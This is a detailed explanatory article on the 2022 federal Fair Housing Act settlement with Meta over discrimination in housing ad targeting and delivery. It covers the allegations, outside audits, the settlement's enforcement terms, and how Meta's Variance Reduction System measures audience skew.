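# United States v. Meta Platforms: the 2022 settlement over discrimination in housing ads

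## How the government made its case against Meta's housing ads

On 21 June 2022 the United States sued Meta Platforms (Facebook, Inc. until 2021), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in federal court in Manhattan, alleging that its advertising system discriminated in selecting who saw housing ads. The same day, both sides asked the court to approve a settlement. Meta denied liability but agreed to retire one targeting tool, pay a civil penalty of $115,054 and build a new system, the Variance Reduction System (VRS). The VRS is meant to make the audience that sees a housing ad more similar in make-up to the audience eligible to see it.

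The suit rested on the Fair Housing Act, the 1968 federal law against housing discrimination by race, color, religion, sex, disability, familial status or national origin. In *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, the Department of Justice called it the department's first case challenging algorithmic bias under the Act. But private groups had already sued the company under the Act in 2018, and the federal housing department had brought its own charge in 2019.

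### The law and the two stages of an online ad

The FHA makes it unlawful to make, print or publish an ad for the sale or rental of a dwelling that indicates a preference, limitation or discrimination on any of the seven grounds, or to cause someone else to do so. A regulation under the Act also prohibits choosing media or locations that "deny a particular segment of the housing market information about housing opportunities" because of a protected trait. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) relied on this regulation in its *Charge of Discrimination* of March 2019. The government's case was about how ads circulated, which can break the law even when their text is lawful.

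The government pleaded two legal theories of discrimination, disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a practice that is neutral on its face but disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. Under this second theory, the plaintiff does not need to prove intent. The defendant can respond that the practice serves a legitimate interest, and the two sides then argue over whether a less discriminatory practice would serve that interest as well.

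HUD's charge also described the two stages of an online ad. In the targeting stage the advertiser uses the platform's tools to say who may see the ad; these users are the Eligible Audience. In the delivery stage the platform chooses which of them do see it, the Actual Audience. (The settlement later gave the terms exact meanings. The Eligible Audience became users who fit the advertiser's targeting choices and saw any ad on Meta's platforms in the last 30 days, and the Actual Audience became those among them who received the ad at least once.)

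The second stage matters because an advertiser seldom buys enough displays to reach everyone in the chosen audience. In an example from *Liapes v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023), a later ruling by the California Court of Appeal, an advertiser picks an audience of 500,000 people but pays for only 50,000 impressions, or single displays of an ad to a user. Meta chooses who sees the ad by auction. Whenever there is room to show a user an ad, the system scores every ad for which that user is eligible, combining the advertiser's bid, a prediction of how likely the user is to click or otherwise respond, and a measure of the ad's quality. Meta shows the ad with the highest total. A landlord who sets no limits on the audience can therefore still reach mostly one group, if the predicted response rates for that group are higher.

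### From HUD to federal court

HUD's assistant secretary for fair housing filed an administrative complaint against Meta, then called Facebook, on 13 August 2018. After an investigation, HUD found reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the law, and it issued a charge, or formal accusation, on 28 March 2019. An administrative law judge would have heard the case, but on 16 April the company used its right to choose a federal court instead. Under the Fair Housing Act, that choice obliges the Attorney General to sue.

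The suit came more than three years later. Meta agreed to suspend the filing deadline while the two sides negotiated, and the suspension ran to 21 June 2022, the day the department filed. The suit's three allegations left out HUD's earlier objection to pricing. HUD had cited a help page on which the company told advertisers that if men were cheaper and easier to reach than women, the system would automatically spend more of the budget on men.

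Private plaintiffs had meanwhile addressed part of the problem before the government did. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organization, sued in March 2018 with regional fair housing groups, and settled a year later along with the plaintiffs in four other actions. Their lawyers, ECBAWM (2019), announced a payment of $2.45 million to the fair housing groups. The ACLU's *Summary of Settlements Between Civil Rights Advocates and Facebook* (2019) lists the changes the company agreed to make. Advertisers of housing, jobs and credit would have to use a separate portal that barred targeting by gender, age, "multicultural affinity" or zip code and set a minimum radius of 15 miles around any chosen place. The company would also remove several personal traits from its tool for finding lookalike customers, and publish all current housing ads on a page that anyone could search. The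 National Fair Housing Alliance's *Facebook Settlement* (2019) gives September and December 2019 as the deadlines.

The plaintiffs obtained much less on ad delivery, where the company promised to work with outside experts to study possible unintended bias in its algorithms. In *United States Attorney Resolves Groundbreaking Suit Against Meta Platforms, Inc*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York said its own suit was meant to fill this gap.

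### What the government alleged

The Department of Justice's complaint, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2022), begins with what it calls trait-based targeting, the menus advertisers used to build an audience. Meta had offered a toggle for sex, labels such as "New Moms" and "parents with toddlers", interests such as "Wheelchair ramp" and "Orthodox Judaism", and "multicultural affinity" groups, which included "African American (US)". Advertisers could use these to include or exclude people. In October 2016 the company approved housing ads that excluded its African American, Asian American and Spanish-dominant Hispanic groups. The next month it said it would disable the feature for housing. A year later, after "ethnic affinity" had been renamed "multicultural affinity", it approved rental ads with the same exclusions, and others that excluded mothers or people interested in Braille.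 Early in 2018 it approved housing ads for men only and for women only. HUD's investigators created similar test ads and got no warning that the ads would be illegal.

The company said at the time that an "affinity" tracked a person's interest in an ethnicity, not the person's own ethnicity. In response, the department cited a company executive's statement to a 2016 conference panel that the system could identify who was in the African American demographic.

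These examples are good evidence of what the menus allowed, but not of how often real landlords used them, since the complaint attributes many of the ads to "would-be" advertisers and gives no totals. The department dated most of this conduct to before the changes of 2019, and its case that the problem continued was weak. It argued that Meta still had no effective way to recognize every housing ad, and that in April 2021 advertisers could still use options the company had said were gone, though the ads in the April 2021 example were for credit, not housing.

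The Justice Department argued that Meta was liable for disparate treatment even though advertisers chose whom to exclude, because Meta had created the categories, sorted its users into them, carried out the exclusions and shown deliberate indifference to what advertisers were doing. It pleaded disparate impact in the alternative, arguing that the targeting menus reduced protected groups' chances of seeing housing ads and that no business necessity justified them.

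The second allegation concerned lookalike targeting, in which an advertiser starts with a "source audience" and a machine-learning algorithm finds other users who resemble it. The source audience may be visitors to the advertiser's website, users of its app, people who have engaged with its posts, or customers whose email addresses Meta matches to accounts. A firm might supply a list of its 100 best customers and receive a far larger audience of strangers. If the customers are mostly of one sex or religion, and the algorithm can match users on sex or religion, the larger audience will also be skewed toward that group.

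Until 2019 the algorithm could use race, sex and religion, among other things, and the department said the company had acknowledged that it did. The company then introduced a modified version for housing ads, Special Ad Audience, which was not supposed to consider age, gender, religious views or zip code. In at least one published test, the change made little difference for sex. With an all-male source audience, the old tool delivered an ad to an audience that was 99% male, and the new one to an audience that was more than 95% male. What people like, visit and buy is related to their sex, so an algorithm that looks for similar people will pick up on sex whether or not it has a field for it. The department alleged that company employees had recognized this in 2018.

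The Justice Department alleged that Meta had intentionally discriminated by using protected traits directly, and was still doing so by using data that encoded them. Intent is harder to prove for the period after 2019, because the claim rests on what Meta knew about its data rather than on its putting protected traits into the model. The disparate impact claim, which the department pleaded "at least based on sex", doesn't require proof of intent.

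### Delivery by prediction

The third allegation was new, and all the conduct it covered was ongoing. It concerned what the complaint calls the Personalization Algorithms, the models that predict how a user will respond to an ad. Meta's ad auction uses those predictions. The private settlement had not changed these models.

The Department of Justice based its disparate treatment claim on how Meta designed its models. Meta gave these models all the data it held on its users, including profile details, membership of groups with names like "Single Black Mothers", and the data behind the affinity categories it had removed from the menus. The department alleged that Meta acknowledged in 2018 that race and sex were among the variables. The models would use such a trait where it helped to predict clicks, and Meta had neither blocked them from doing so nor corrected the results. A defendant might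 reply that a model built to predict clicks sorts people by their likely behavior and not "because of" race, but no court had to decide whether that was right.

The complaint also describes a feedback loop. Before 2019, some advertisers had excluded protected groups from housing ads. People who never received the ads could not click on them, so the record made them look uninterested. A model with access to that record would keep underestimating their interest and send them fewer housing ads, long after the exclusion menus had disappeared. This mechanism is plausible, but the department offered no measurement of it.

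The government tested how Meta's system delivered housing ads. Testers took real, randomly selected ads for single-family homes in two adjacent towns in the Southern District of New York, one more than 60% African American and the other more than 90% White. They placed over 150 ads with an audience living near the towns but not in them. The audience had equal numbers of Black and White residents, and the two groups were similar in income, age and sex. Meta's system delivered the ads more than 80,000 times, disproportionately showing ads for the mostly White town to White users and ads for the mostly Black town to Black users. The Justice Department said further tests ruled out users' expressed interest in one town or the other as the explanation. Tests in other parts of the country also found racial disparities.

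This evidence is the strongest in the complaint because it addresses the most obvious alternative explanations (income, age and where people live). It also bears on a long-standing concern under the Act, since this kind of steering would tend to keep segregated towns segregated. But the department described the disparity only as "substantial and highly statistically significant" and gave no percentages, so a reader cannot tell whether it was a few percentage points or forty. Meta also never contested the method in court.

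### An outside experiment from 2019

When HUD issued its charge in 2019, the company responded that the agency had "no evidence" that delivery played a part in discrimination. Within a week, Ali, Korolova and colleagues published some quantitative evidence that it did in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019). Earlier work had focused on targeting, most notably a 2016 investigation in which reporters from the news organization ProPublica ran housing ads that excluded users by "ethnic affinity". Ali and colleagues used the same neutral targeting for each ad and tested whether different ads would still reach different people.

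Facebook reports the gender and location of the people who see an ad but not their race, so the researchers used location as a proxy for race. From North Carolina's public voter records, which list each voter's race, they built an audience of 400,000 white voters in one set of media markets and 400,000 Black voters in another. If Facebook reported that an ad had reached someone in Raleigh, that person was almost certainly white, while someone in Charlotte was almost certainly Black. The researchers then built a second audience with the races swapped between the markets and ran every housing ad on both, so that a local preference for, say, cheap houses would not be mistaken for a racial difference.

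The ads offered homes to rent or buy, from fixer-uppers to luxury properties, and all ran during the same 12 hours with the same bidding strategy. The audience was an estimated 27% white for luxury rentals and 49% white for cheap houses for sale. There was little skew by gender.

The 27% is best compared with the results of ads that ran at the same time with the same targeting, not with 50%. A control ad that only linked to Google also reached an audience roughly 72% Black, perhaps because more of the Black voters on the list had Facebook accounts or were online at the time. The gap of about 22 percentage points between ads that ran side by side is hard to explain by anything other than the ads themselves and how the system handled them.

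A further experiment suggested how the system skewed audiences. Ali and colleagues ran ads with stereotypically masculine or feminine pictures made almost entirely transparent, so users saw only a blank white square and had no reason to react differently. Yet when the ads were open to all US adults, the "masculine" squares reached an audience about 60% male and the "feminine" ones about 45% male. Software must have been classifying the images and predicting who would like them before any user had responded. An ad's budget also affected who saw it. The same ad reached an audience more than 55% male on a very low budget and less than 45% male on a high one, apparently because women cost more to reach.

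The researchers acknowledged limits to their study. They tested only a handful of their own ads, could not generalize to all housing ads, and treated race as either Black or white. They also did not match their audiences by income, which the government later did. The two pieces of evidence complement each other fairly well. The government used real listings and better controls but published no effect size, which the academics did publish, although they had to write their own ads.

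### Meta's answer and the later rulings

According to the Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motion for Approval* (2022), the joint brief asking the judge to approve the settlement, Meta denied all wrongdoing, disputed that the FHA applied to its conduct, and settled to avoid litigation. Publicly, Austin (2022), Meta's vice president of civil rights, presented the new delivery system in *Expanding Our Work on Ads Fairness* as a pioneering advance developed over more than a year of collaboration with HUD, and said Meta would extend it to job and credit ads. A judge reviewing a settlement does not decide who was right, so the court did not resolve whether the FHA applies to ad-delivery algorithms.

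If the case had continued, Meta would probably have raised Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online platforms from liability as publishers of other people's content. Meta had used that defense before, arguing that advertisers alone decided where and when their ads ran. Three courts have since rejected the defense in similar cases, all at an early stage when judges assume the plaintiff's allegations are true.

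The closest case on the statute is *Vargas v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023), in which users who said they had missed housing ads sued under the Fair Housing Act. The Ninth Circuit revived the suit by two votes to one, in a ruling that does not bind later courts. The majority held that a company helps develop the content, and does not just publish it, when it creates the categories, sorts users into them and gives advertisers buttons to exclude them. The dissenting judge would have dismissed the case because no plaintiff could point to an ad she had been denied.

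In *Liapes*, also in 2023, the California Court of Appeal let a 48-year-old woman sue over life insurance ads under the state's Unruh Civil Rights Act. That law generally requires proof of intentional discrimination, so disparate impact, one of the government's two theories in the federal case, is not enough. In *Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?*, Goldman (2023) criticized the ruling for treating ad targeting like a retail sale and for ignoring that life insurers routinely set prices by age and gender.

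*Equal Rights Center v. Meta* is the closest case to the government's third allegation because it also concerns how Meta delivers ads. The plaintiff, a civil rights group, alleges that Meta's algorithm steers for-profit colleges' ads toward Black users and public colleges' ads toward white users. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) allowed the claim to proceed under the District of Columbia's human rights and consumer protection laws. According to ECBAWM, which represents the plaintiff, the judge was not persuaded by any of Meta's arguments, including its Section 230 defense.

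## What the settlement required and how it could be enforced

The settlement bound Meta as a court order, whether or not the government could have won at trial. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) covers ads on Facebook, Instagram and Messenger for home sales and rentals, mortgages, homeowner's insurance and home appraisals. It does not cover ads that Meta places on outside apps through its Audience Network. Most of the terms address one of the government's three allegations, which concerned targeting menus, lookalike audiences and ad delivery.

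### Targeting menus and the ads they apply to

The complaint about targeting menus mostly concerned past conduct, and the remedy is mostly a promise by Meta to maintain the limits it had accepted in the private settlement of 2019. Housing advertisers may not use any option that Meta determines is a direct descriptor of a protected group, or "semantically or conceptually related" to one. This rule covers all seven characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act.

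The settlement gives the government a new right to object to options Meta wants to add to the housing menus. Meta must first show each option to the government, which has 30 days to respond. If the two sides can't agree, Meta needs the court's permission. This partly addresses the department's worry that Meta could easily reverse the 2019 changes.

The test is weak because it depends on an option's name. "Wheelchair ramp" plainly fails, but an interest in a magazine whose readers nearly all share one religion might pass. Meta also makes the first judgment about its existing options, since the 30-day review applies only to new ones.

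The settlement's other limits on housing ads work only if Meta can identify those ads, and the department had alleged that Meta had no effective way to do so. Under the agreement, Meta must keep screening ads before it approves them, by software or human review, and make "commercially reasonable efforts" to improve that screening. Every four months it must report how many ads it sampled, how many it wrongly labeled as housing and how many housing ads it missed. The missed ads matter most because the other limits aren't applied to them. But the agreement sets no maximum error rate, so Meta could report a high one without breaking this term.

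The settlement also imposes several smaller duties that support the main ones. Meta must keep its searchable library of current housing ads and tell users about it, so that people can find ads the system never showed them. Advertisers must keep certifying that they obey anti-discrimination law, and Meta must keep giving them educational material about it. Within a year, Meta also had to train seven groups of its staff on the Fair Housing Act, including the leaders of the ads business, its product lawyers and the engineers who work on ad ranking. The training addresses the department's claim that people inside the company had known about the problem since 2018, but it doesn't itself change how the ad models work.

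### Why Meta had to give up Special Ad Audience

Meta had to stop delivering housing ads through Special Ad Audience by 31 December 2022, and it could not offer housing advertisers the older Lookalike tool instead. Meta had tried a milder fix in 2019, when it withheld some profile fields from the algorithm. An audit published in December 2019, the source of the complaint's figures on all-male source audiences, showed that this had achieved little.

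Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, used public voter records to build source audiences whose make-up they knew. To test for sex, they drew lists of 10,000 New York voters with different shares of men. From each list they had Facebook build one Lookalike audience and one Special Ad audience, each equal to 1% of the US population, and they ran the same plain ad for Google's search page to both. When the list was all female, the Lookalike tool delivered the ad to an audience that was 96.1% female, and the newer Special Ad tool, which had no access to the gender field, delivered it to one that was 91.2% female. In the test for age, a list of voters aged 18 to 24 produced an audience with an average age of about 22 under either tool.

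Race was harder to test because Facebook does not report it. The researchers compared Facebook's estimates of an audience's size with and without known North Carolina voters to work out how many of those voters the audience contained. A Special Ad audience built from 10,000 Black voters included about 62% of the Black voters on a much larger list and 12% of the white voters on a matching one. The old tool's figures were 61% and 16%, so the gap did not shrink in that run. When the researchers repeated the test with 20 separate lists for each race, the new tool's skew was slightly smaller but did not disappear. Most people in these audiences were on neither voter list, so the researchers called the racial result suggestive rather than conclusive.

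They also tested the tool as an employer might, using Facebook's own staff as the source audience and advertising a generic job search to the people the tool found. That audience was 88% male, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of the staff-based audience and 15% of the random one.

Sapiezynski and colleagues thought that the remaining data still carried the information in the removed fields. They did not accuse Facebook of building the tool incorrectly or of breaking the 2019 settlement. If they were right, deleting a few more fields would not have helped much, and retiring the tool was the more reliable remedy. That remedy was incomplete, because an advertiser can also show an ad directly to its source audience, such as its existing customers, and the agreement contains no comparable ban on that.

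### The duty to change ad delivery

The audit also found that skew arose during ad delivery, after targeting was finished, so better targeting rules could not have been enough. The researchers sent different job ads to a single Special Ad audience, built from random users and roughly balanced by sex. The ad for supermarket jobs reached an audience that was 72% female, while the ad for artificial intelligence jobs reached one that was 66% male.

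To address the allegation about ad delivery, the settlement required Meta to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS). The system had to reduce differences in sex and estimated race or ethnicity between the users eligible to see a housing ad and those who actually saw it. Meta would take sex from users' profiles and estimate race and ethnicity from surname and place of residence, using a privacy-protecting version of Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG).

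The agreement required Meta to correct the results but let it decide how. Meta did not have to remove any of the user data or old click records that the department had objected to in its complaint. Regulating the results was sensible after the 2019 approach failed, but the agreement's effect depends on how the two sides measure those results and how much correction they demand.

The remedy also covers only characteristics that Meta can measure. The government alleged discrimination on seven grounds, but the VRS covers only sex and race or ethnicity. One of the main criticisms in Ebadolahi (2025), *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer for the nonprofit Upturn, is that the system does nothing about disability or national origin, or about discrimination based on a combination of traits, such as being both Black and female. A system could show an ad to the right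 share of women and the right share of Black users but still show it to too few Black women.

The agreement gives no reason for checking ad delivery only by sex and race. One likely reason is that Meta asks every user for their sex and can estimate race, but has no equally simple way to estimate who is disabled. The evidence was also uneven. The government's own delivery tests concerned race, and it alleged an effect "at least based on race" in the disparate impact part of its delivery claim. Users with disabilities, religious minorities and families with children got the limits on targeting menus and the end of Special Ad Audience, but no check on whether the delivery models steer housing ads away from them.

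### A deal in two stages

When the parties signed the agreement in June 2022, they had not decided how far the Variance Reduction System (VRS) had to reduce the differences, by sex and estimated race or ethnicity, between the users eligible to see a housing ad and those who saw it. They had until 16 December to agree on numerical targets, called compliance metrics. In the meantime, Meta had to report to the government every month on its development and testing of the system.

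If the government and Meta failed to agree, the whole settlement would become void after 31 December 2022 and both sides would return to their earlier legal positions. Meta would also have been free of the ban on Special Ad Audience, because the ban took full effect on the day the settlement would have lapsed. If they agreed, the settlement would last four years from the date the court entered it.

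Under the settlement, both sides had to agree to the targets, so either could have refused. The Department of Justice publicly presented the decision as the government's, saying that if it concluded that Meta's changes were inadequate, the deal would end and the case would go ahead. The government would release its claims only once Meta put the VRS into operation, so it gave up nothing permanent during the trial period. Both sides could see what the technology could do before they fixed a standard, but the standard would then reflect what Meta's engineers had managed to build by that winter.

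The parties needed slightly more time than the settlement allowed, as the Justice Department (2023) explained in a letter to the judge on behalf of both sides. On 29 December 2022 they told the court that they had an agreement in principle and asked for an extension. The next day the court moved three dates to 9 January 2023: the end of the initial term, the deadline for putting the VRS into operation, and the deadline for telling the court about the targets. Without that order the settlement would have expired at the end of the year. According to Guidehouse, the consulting firm that became the independent Reviewer, the metrics agreement is dated 6 January. The parties notified the court on 9 January, and the settlement's longer term took effect, ending on 27 June 2026.

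### The money

The civil penalty of $115,054 was the most the Fair Housing Act allowed. The Justice Department's *Complaint* (2022) put the company's advertising revenue for 2021 at about $114.9 billion. A year has 31,536,000 seconds, so Meta was earning roughly $3,643 from ads every second:

$114,900,000,000 ÷ 31,536,000 ≈ $3,643 per second

$115,054 ÷ $3,643 ≈ 31.6 seconds

The penalty equaled about half a minute of Meta's advertising revenue, too little to deter a company of its size. Any real cost to Meta came from rebuilding its ad delivery.

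The settlement also set up no fund for users who had missed housing ads. In its complaint, the Department of Justice had asked for damages and for an order that would put victims, as nearly as practicable, in the position they would have been in without the discrimination, but it obtained neither. The agreement created no process for identifying those users, which would have been difficult because people rarely know about an ad they did not see. In their joint brief to the court, the department and Meta described the complaint as seeking injunctive relief and civil penalties, and did not mention the request for damages.

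### What the court approved and what the government gave up

Judge John G. Koeltl, who had also handled the National Fair Housing Alliance's suit, approved the settlement on 27 June 2022, six days after the parties filed it.

Six days is quick for approval, but the legal standard leaves a judge little to examine. The Department of Justice relied on *S.E.C. v. Citigroup Global Markets* (2014), in which the federal appeals court for New York held that a judge should approve a government settlement if it is "fair and reasonable" and any injunction in it would not disserve the public interest. To assess fairness, the judge considers whether the deal is lawful, whether its terms are clear, whether it resolves the claims in the complaint and whether it involved collusion or corruption. The judge must approve the deal unless the record provides a substantial basis for finding that it fails these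 tests. The judge does not consider whether the government could have got more or whether the remedy will work.

The clarity requirement is hard to apply to this settlement. The parties told the court that the key terms were straightforward, and most were, but they had not yet set the targets that would decide how much Meta had to change. When they agreed on the targets six months later, they only had to notify the judge, not seek his approval. The court's approval of the settlement is therefore not evidence that a judge found the targets strict enough.

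In return, the government permanently released all Fair Housing Act claims related to its allegations that it had as of 27 June 2022. It also promised not to bring a new suit over the same subject while the agreement was in force, although it could still enforce the agreement. Private plaintiffs were not parties to the agreement and released no claims.

### From a missed target to the courtroom

The Reviewer was the main check on Meta. Within 45 days of the court's approval, Meta had to propose an independent person or firm with expertise in algorithmic fairness for the role. The government could accept the proposal or name its own candidate, and if they deadlocked, the court would choose. Neither side could propose anyone it had hired or consulted in the case, and candidates had to disclose other work for either side in the previous five years. Meta proposed Guidehouse, and the government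 consented. Meta paid the Reviewer's fees, which created a conflict of interest that the government's veto and the disclosure rule reduced but did not eliminate.

Every four months, Meta had to report whether it had met the targets, and the Reviewer had to verify the report or explain in detail why it could not. The Reviewer's deadline was 25 days after Meta's. Meta had to supply the information "necessary to verify compliance", and the Reviewer could ask for more at any time. If Meta refused a request, it had 10 business days to resolve the dispute with the Reviewer, and then the government and Meta had 20 more. If they still disagreed, they had to go to the court.

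The Reviewer's task was to confirm that the VRS met the agreed numbers. It had no mandate to judge whether those numbers were the right ones, or to investigate discrimination on the five grounds the VRS did not cover. Meta could also require the Reviewer to sign a confidentiality contract and share designated material only with the government, so outside researchers could not repeat its checks.

If Meta missed its targets in one period, it only had to explain the likely cause and its plan for meeting them next time, and the Reviewer had to work with it in good faith. If Meta missed them two periods in a row, either side could begin the formal dispute process. The government would have to send written notice of the violation and allow at least 60 days for talks before it could ask Judge Koeltl for any remedy "authorized by law or equity".

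Meta could have missed its targets for about ten months (two four-month periods plus 60 days of talks) before a judge heard about it. If it had missed them only every other period, it might never have triggered this process, although the government could perhaps have relied on its general right to give notice of any violation. The agreement also set no fine for a missed target. But a judge's power to enforce an existing order is a stronger threat than a new lawsuit, because the government would have needed to show only that Meta missed a target, without having to prove discrimination.

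### Whether oversight has ended

The court's oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. The parties could have jointly asked the judge to change the agreement, and an extension would have required such a request. Either party could also have sought to end the agreement early after a period of talks. There seems to be no public announcement that any of this happened, or that oversight ended on schedule.

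The Justice Department's pages on the case predate the end of the settlement's term, so they don't show whether it ran out. The main case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc*, is dated 21 January 2025, and its latest entry is a Guidehouse report revised in December 2024. The department's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination* (2025) is dated 24 January. The term most likely ran out, since that required no action, but this is an inference from the lack of later information. An order on the court's docket could show otherwise.

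It is also unclear whether Meta has kept the VRS. Ebadolahi described it in June 2025 as in use for housing, job and credit ads. Meta extended it to job and credit ads voluntarily, which suggests that the company did not see the system purely as a burden imposed by the court. Once the term ends, the agreement no longer requires Meta to run the VRS, keep the limits on its menus or leave Special Ad Audience switched off for housing. The government's promise not to sue ends at the same time, and its release does not cover what Meta did after June 2022. Meta would therefore take a legal risk by going back to the old system, but how much depends on whether anyone is willing to sue.

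### The chances of another federal case

The federal government has become much less willing to bring this kind of case. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order directed agencies to give such enforcement low priority and to review existing court settlements that relied on the theory. The case against Meta rested only partly on that theory, so it is unclear whether the order covered this settlement. In January 2026 HUD proposed to remove its disparate-impact regulation and leave the standard to the courts.

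Sapiezynski and colleagues describe a narrower change that HUD proposed in August 2019, during Trump's first term. It would have given defendants a defense if the inputs to their algorithm did not include protected traits or close substitutes for them. Special Ad Audience was based on roughly the same theory, and the audit is good evidence against it.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and the Supreme Court held in 2015, in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*, that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. Private plaintiffs can still bring these claims, and federal lawyers could still sue for intentional discrimination. An intentional discrimination claim would suit a case about menus that let landlords exclude people by race much better than a case about ad delivery, where the government's best evidence was its delivery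 tests, which show an effect more directly than an intention.

Private suits under state and local law are now the more likely route. One such suit, *Equal Rights Center v. Meta*, concerns college ads and rests partly on consumer protection law. Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* explains the argument that Meta misdescribes the quality of its ad system and fails to tell users about discrimination that might lead them to distrust the ads they see. This approach has a precedent in housing, where the Federal Trade Commission used consumer protection law against landlords in two cases in 1968.

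## How Meta measured and changed who saw housing ads

Meta launched the Variance Reduction System (VRS) for US housing ads in January 2023, as the settlement required. Outsiders know the system mainly from Meta's own descriptions. Its white paper, *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), gives much of the reasoning. Timmaraju, Zeng and ten colleagues, who all worked at Meta, set out the mathematics and test results in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

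### The baseline

Meta compares each housing ad's audience with a baseline, an estimate of the mix of groups the ad would reach if delivery followed the advertiser's targeting alone. The agreement Meta signed with the Justice Department weights each eligible user by the number of ads of any kind that the user received in the last 30 days:

Baseline share of a group = impressions received by eligible users in the group ÷ impressions received by all eligible users

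Suppose an ad has 1,000 eligible users, half of them women. If each woman saw 80 ads in the past month and each man saw 120, women received 40,000 of the 100,000 impressions. The baseline for women is therefore 40%, even though they are half of the eligible users, and an ad that gives women 40% of its impressions counts as perfectly balanced.

Meta cannot know who will open its apps while an ad is running, so it weights users by their recent impressions as a forecast. Someone who scrolls for hours also gives Meta many more chances to show an ad than someone who opens the apps once a week.

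The drawback is that the standard for fair delivery is based on past delivery. Ebadolahi argues that nondiscrimination goals should not depend on earlier delivery outcomes. How much this matters depends on why the groups' totals differ. The formula counts every kind of ad, so steering housing ads away from Black users would not lower their baseline if other ads replaced them. But the baseline falls for a group that uses the apps less or gets fewer ads per visit, and a smaller share of housing ads for that group then counts as fair. Neither of Meta's papers gives figures on how far baselines differ from simple head counts.

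The baseline also takes the advertiser's chosen audience as given. Timmaraju and colleagues defend this by saying that Meta already restricts targeting for housing ads. But if a landlord uploads a customer list that is mostly male, the baseline will be mostly male too, and the VRS will steer delivery toward it. Even a balanced list can produce an uneven baseline. For *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Imana, Shen and colleagues uploaded equal numbers of Black and White voters. Meta found accounts for more of the White voters, so the matched audience was about 43% Black. Under the VRS, about 42% of impressions went to Black users.

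Meta raised a different concern, that the baseline ignores how interested each group is in an ad. It pointed out that comparisons in hiring account for qualifications and those in lending account for finances. Still, it agreed with the government to use the eligible audience as the baseline. That seems the better choice for housing, because Meta infers interest largely from past behavior, which the feedback loop alleged by the government would have distorted.

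### Estimating sex and race

When Meta calculates the split by sex, it leaves out users whose profiles do not state their sex. Race is harder to measure because Meta does not ask users for it. Meta says outside privacy and civil rights experts recommended that it avoid collecting or inferring the race of identifiable individuals. It therefore estimates race for groups of users with BISG, the method named in the settlement and developed by the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

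BISG combines census data on surnames and places to estimate a person's race. Suppose half the people with a user's surname are Black and half are White, and the user's ZIP code contains three times as large a share of the country's Black population as of its White population. The odds that the user is Black then rise from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%.

Meta then applies a 50% threshold, so this user counts as Black, although one in four such users is White. Such errors mix the groups together and can make a real gap between them look smaller. Imana and colleagues warn that ignoring them may lead Meta to underestimate disparities. Guidehouse, the independent Reviewer, tested the threshold on artificial data it had created. According to its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), measured variance was sensitive to the threshold, but 50% was reasonable because it matched academic,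 industry and regulatory practice. This supports Meta's choice as conventional but doesn't show that the estimates are accurate for its users.

BISG distinguishes six racial and ethnic groups, but the VRS uses only four: Black, Hispanic, White and everyone else. Meta says its privacy protections made the smallest groups too hard to measure in small batches. As a result, an ad could reach many Asian users and no Native American users and still look balanced.

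Meta calculates its compliance figures from a sample of the eligible audience. It normally requests 6,000 users, which gives a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points for a share near 50%. Weighting by impressions widens the margin, because a few users with many impressions can strongly affect the result. Guidehouse found that the sampling did not favor any group.

### The cost of privacy

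Meta adds random noise to each group's impression count, a technique called differential privacy, so that the totals reveal little about any one user. In one version that Timmaraju and colleagues describe, the noise follows a bell curve with this statistical variance:

σ² = 2 ln(1.25/δ) ÷ ε²

The parameters ε and δ set the strength of the protection, and smaller values mean more noise. Because impressions arrive continuously, Meta adds fresh noise to every batch of *k* impressions.

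Meta has not published *k* or ε, as Imana and colleagues point out, so the effect can only be illustrated with invented values. If ε = 0.5, δ = 0.00001 and *k* = 15, the typical error in one group's count is about 10 impressions, which makes a single batch of 15 almost useless. The errors partly cancel as batches accumulate, so the typical error is about 97 impressions out of 1,500 (6.5%) after 100 batches and about 306 out of 15,000 (2%) after 1,000. The noise therefore distorts measurements most for ads with few impressions.

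When noise pushes a count below zero, Meta resets the count to zero, which can make the results look better than they are. Guidehouse found that this may reduce the measured variance of ads with few impressions, though it considered the practice reasonable.

Imana and colleagues question whether the noise is necessary, because anyone who knows a person's surname and ZIP code can run BISG, and Meta shares the compliance data only with the Reviewer. Meta answers that it also wants to stop the VRS from learning individuals' traits and acting on them.

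### Turning the gap into a number

For each ad, Meta calculates one variance for sex and another for race:

Variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |delivered share − baseline share|

This example uses invented figures:

| Group | Baseline share | Delivered share | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 15% | 25% | 10 points |
| Hispanic | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| White | 55% | 45% | 10 points |
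| Other | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

The differences add up to 20 points, and half of that is a variance of 10%. The formula halves the sum because it counts each misplaced impression twice, as a surplus for one group and a shortfall for another. Here, moving 10% of all impressions from Black users to White users would make the distribution match the baseline exactly.

The formula works for any number of groups, but it doesn't show which groups gained and which lost. An ad that under-delivered to Black users by 10 points could have the same variance as this one. A group that made up 5% of the baseline could receive no impressions, and the variance could still be only 5%, the stricter of the two thresholds in the compliance metrics. Because Meta measures each ad separately, a consistent bias can also go unnoticed. Every housing ad in the country could fall four points short for Black users and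 still pass.

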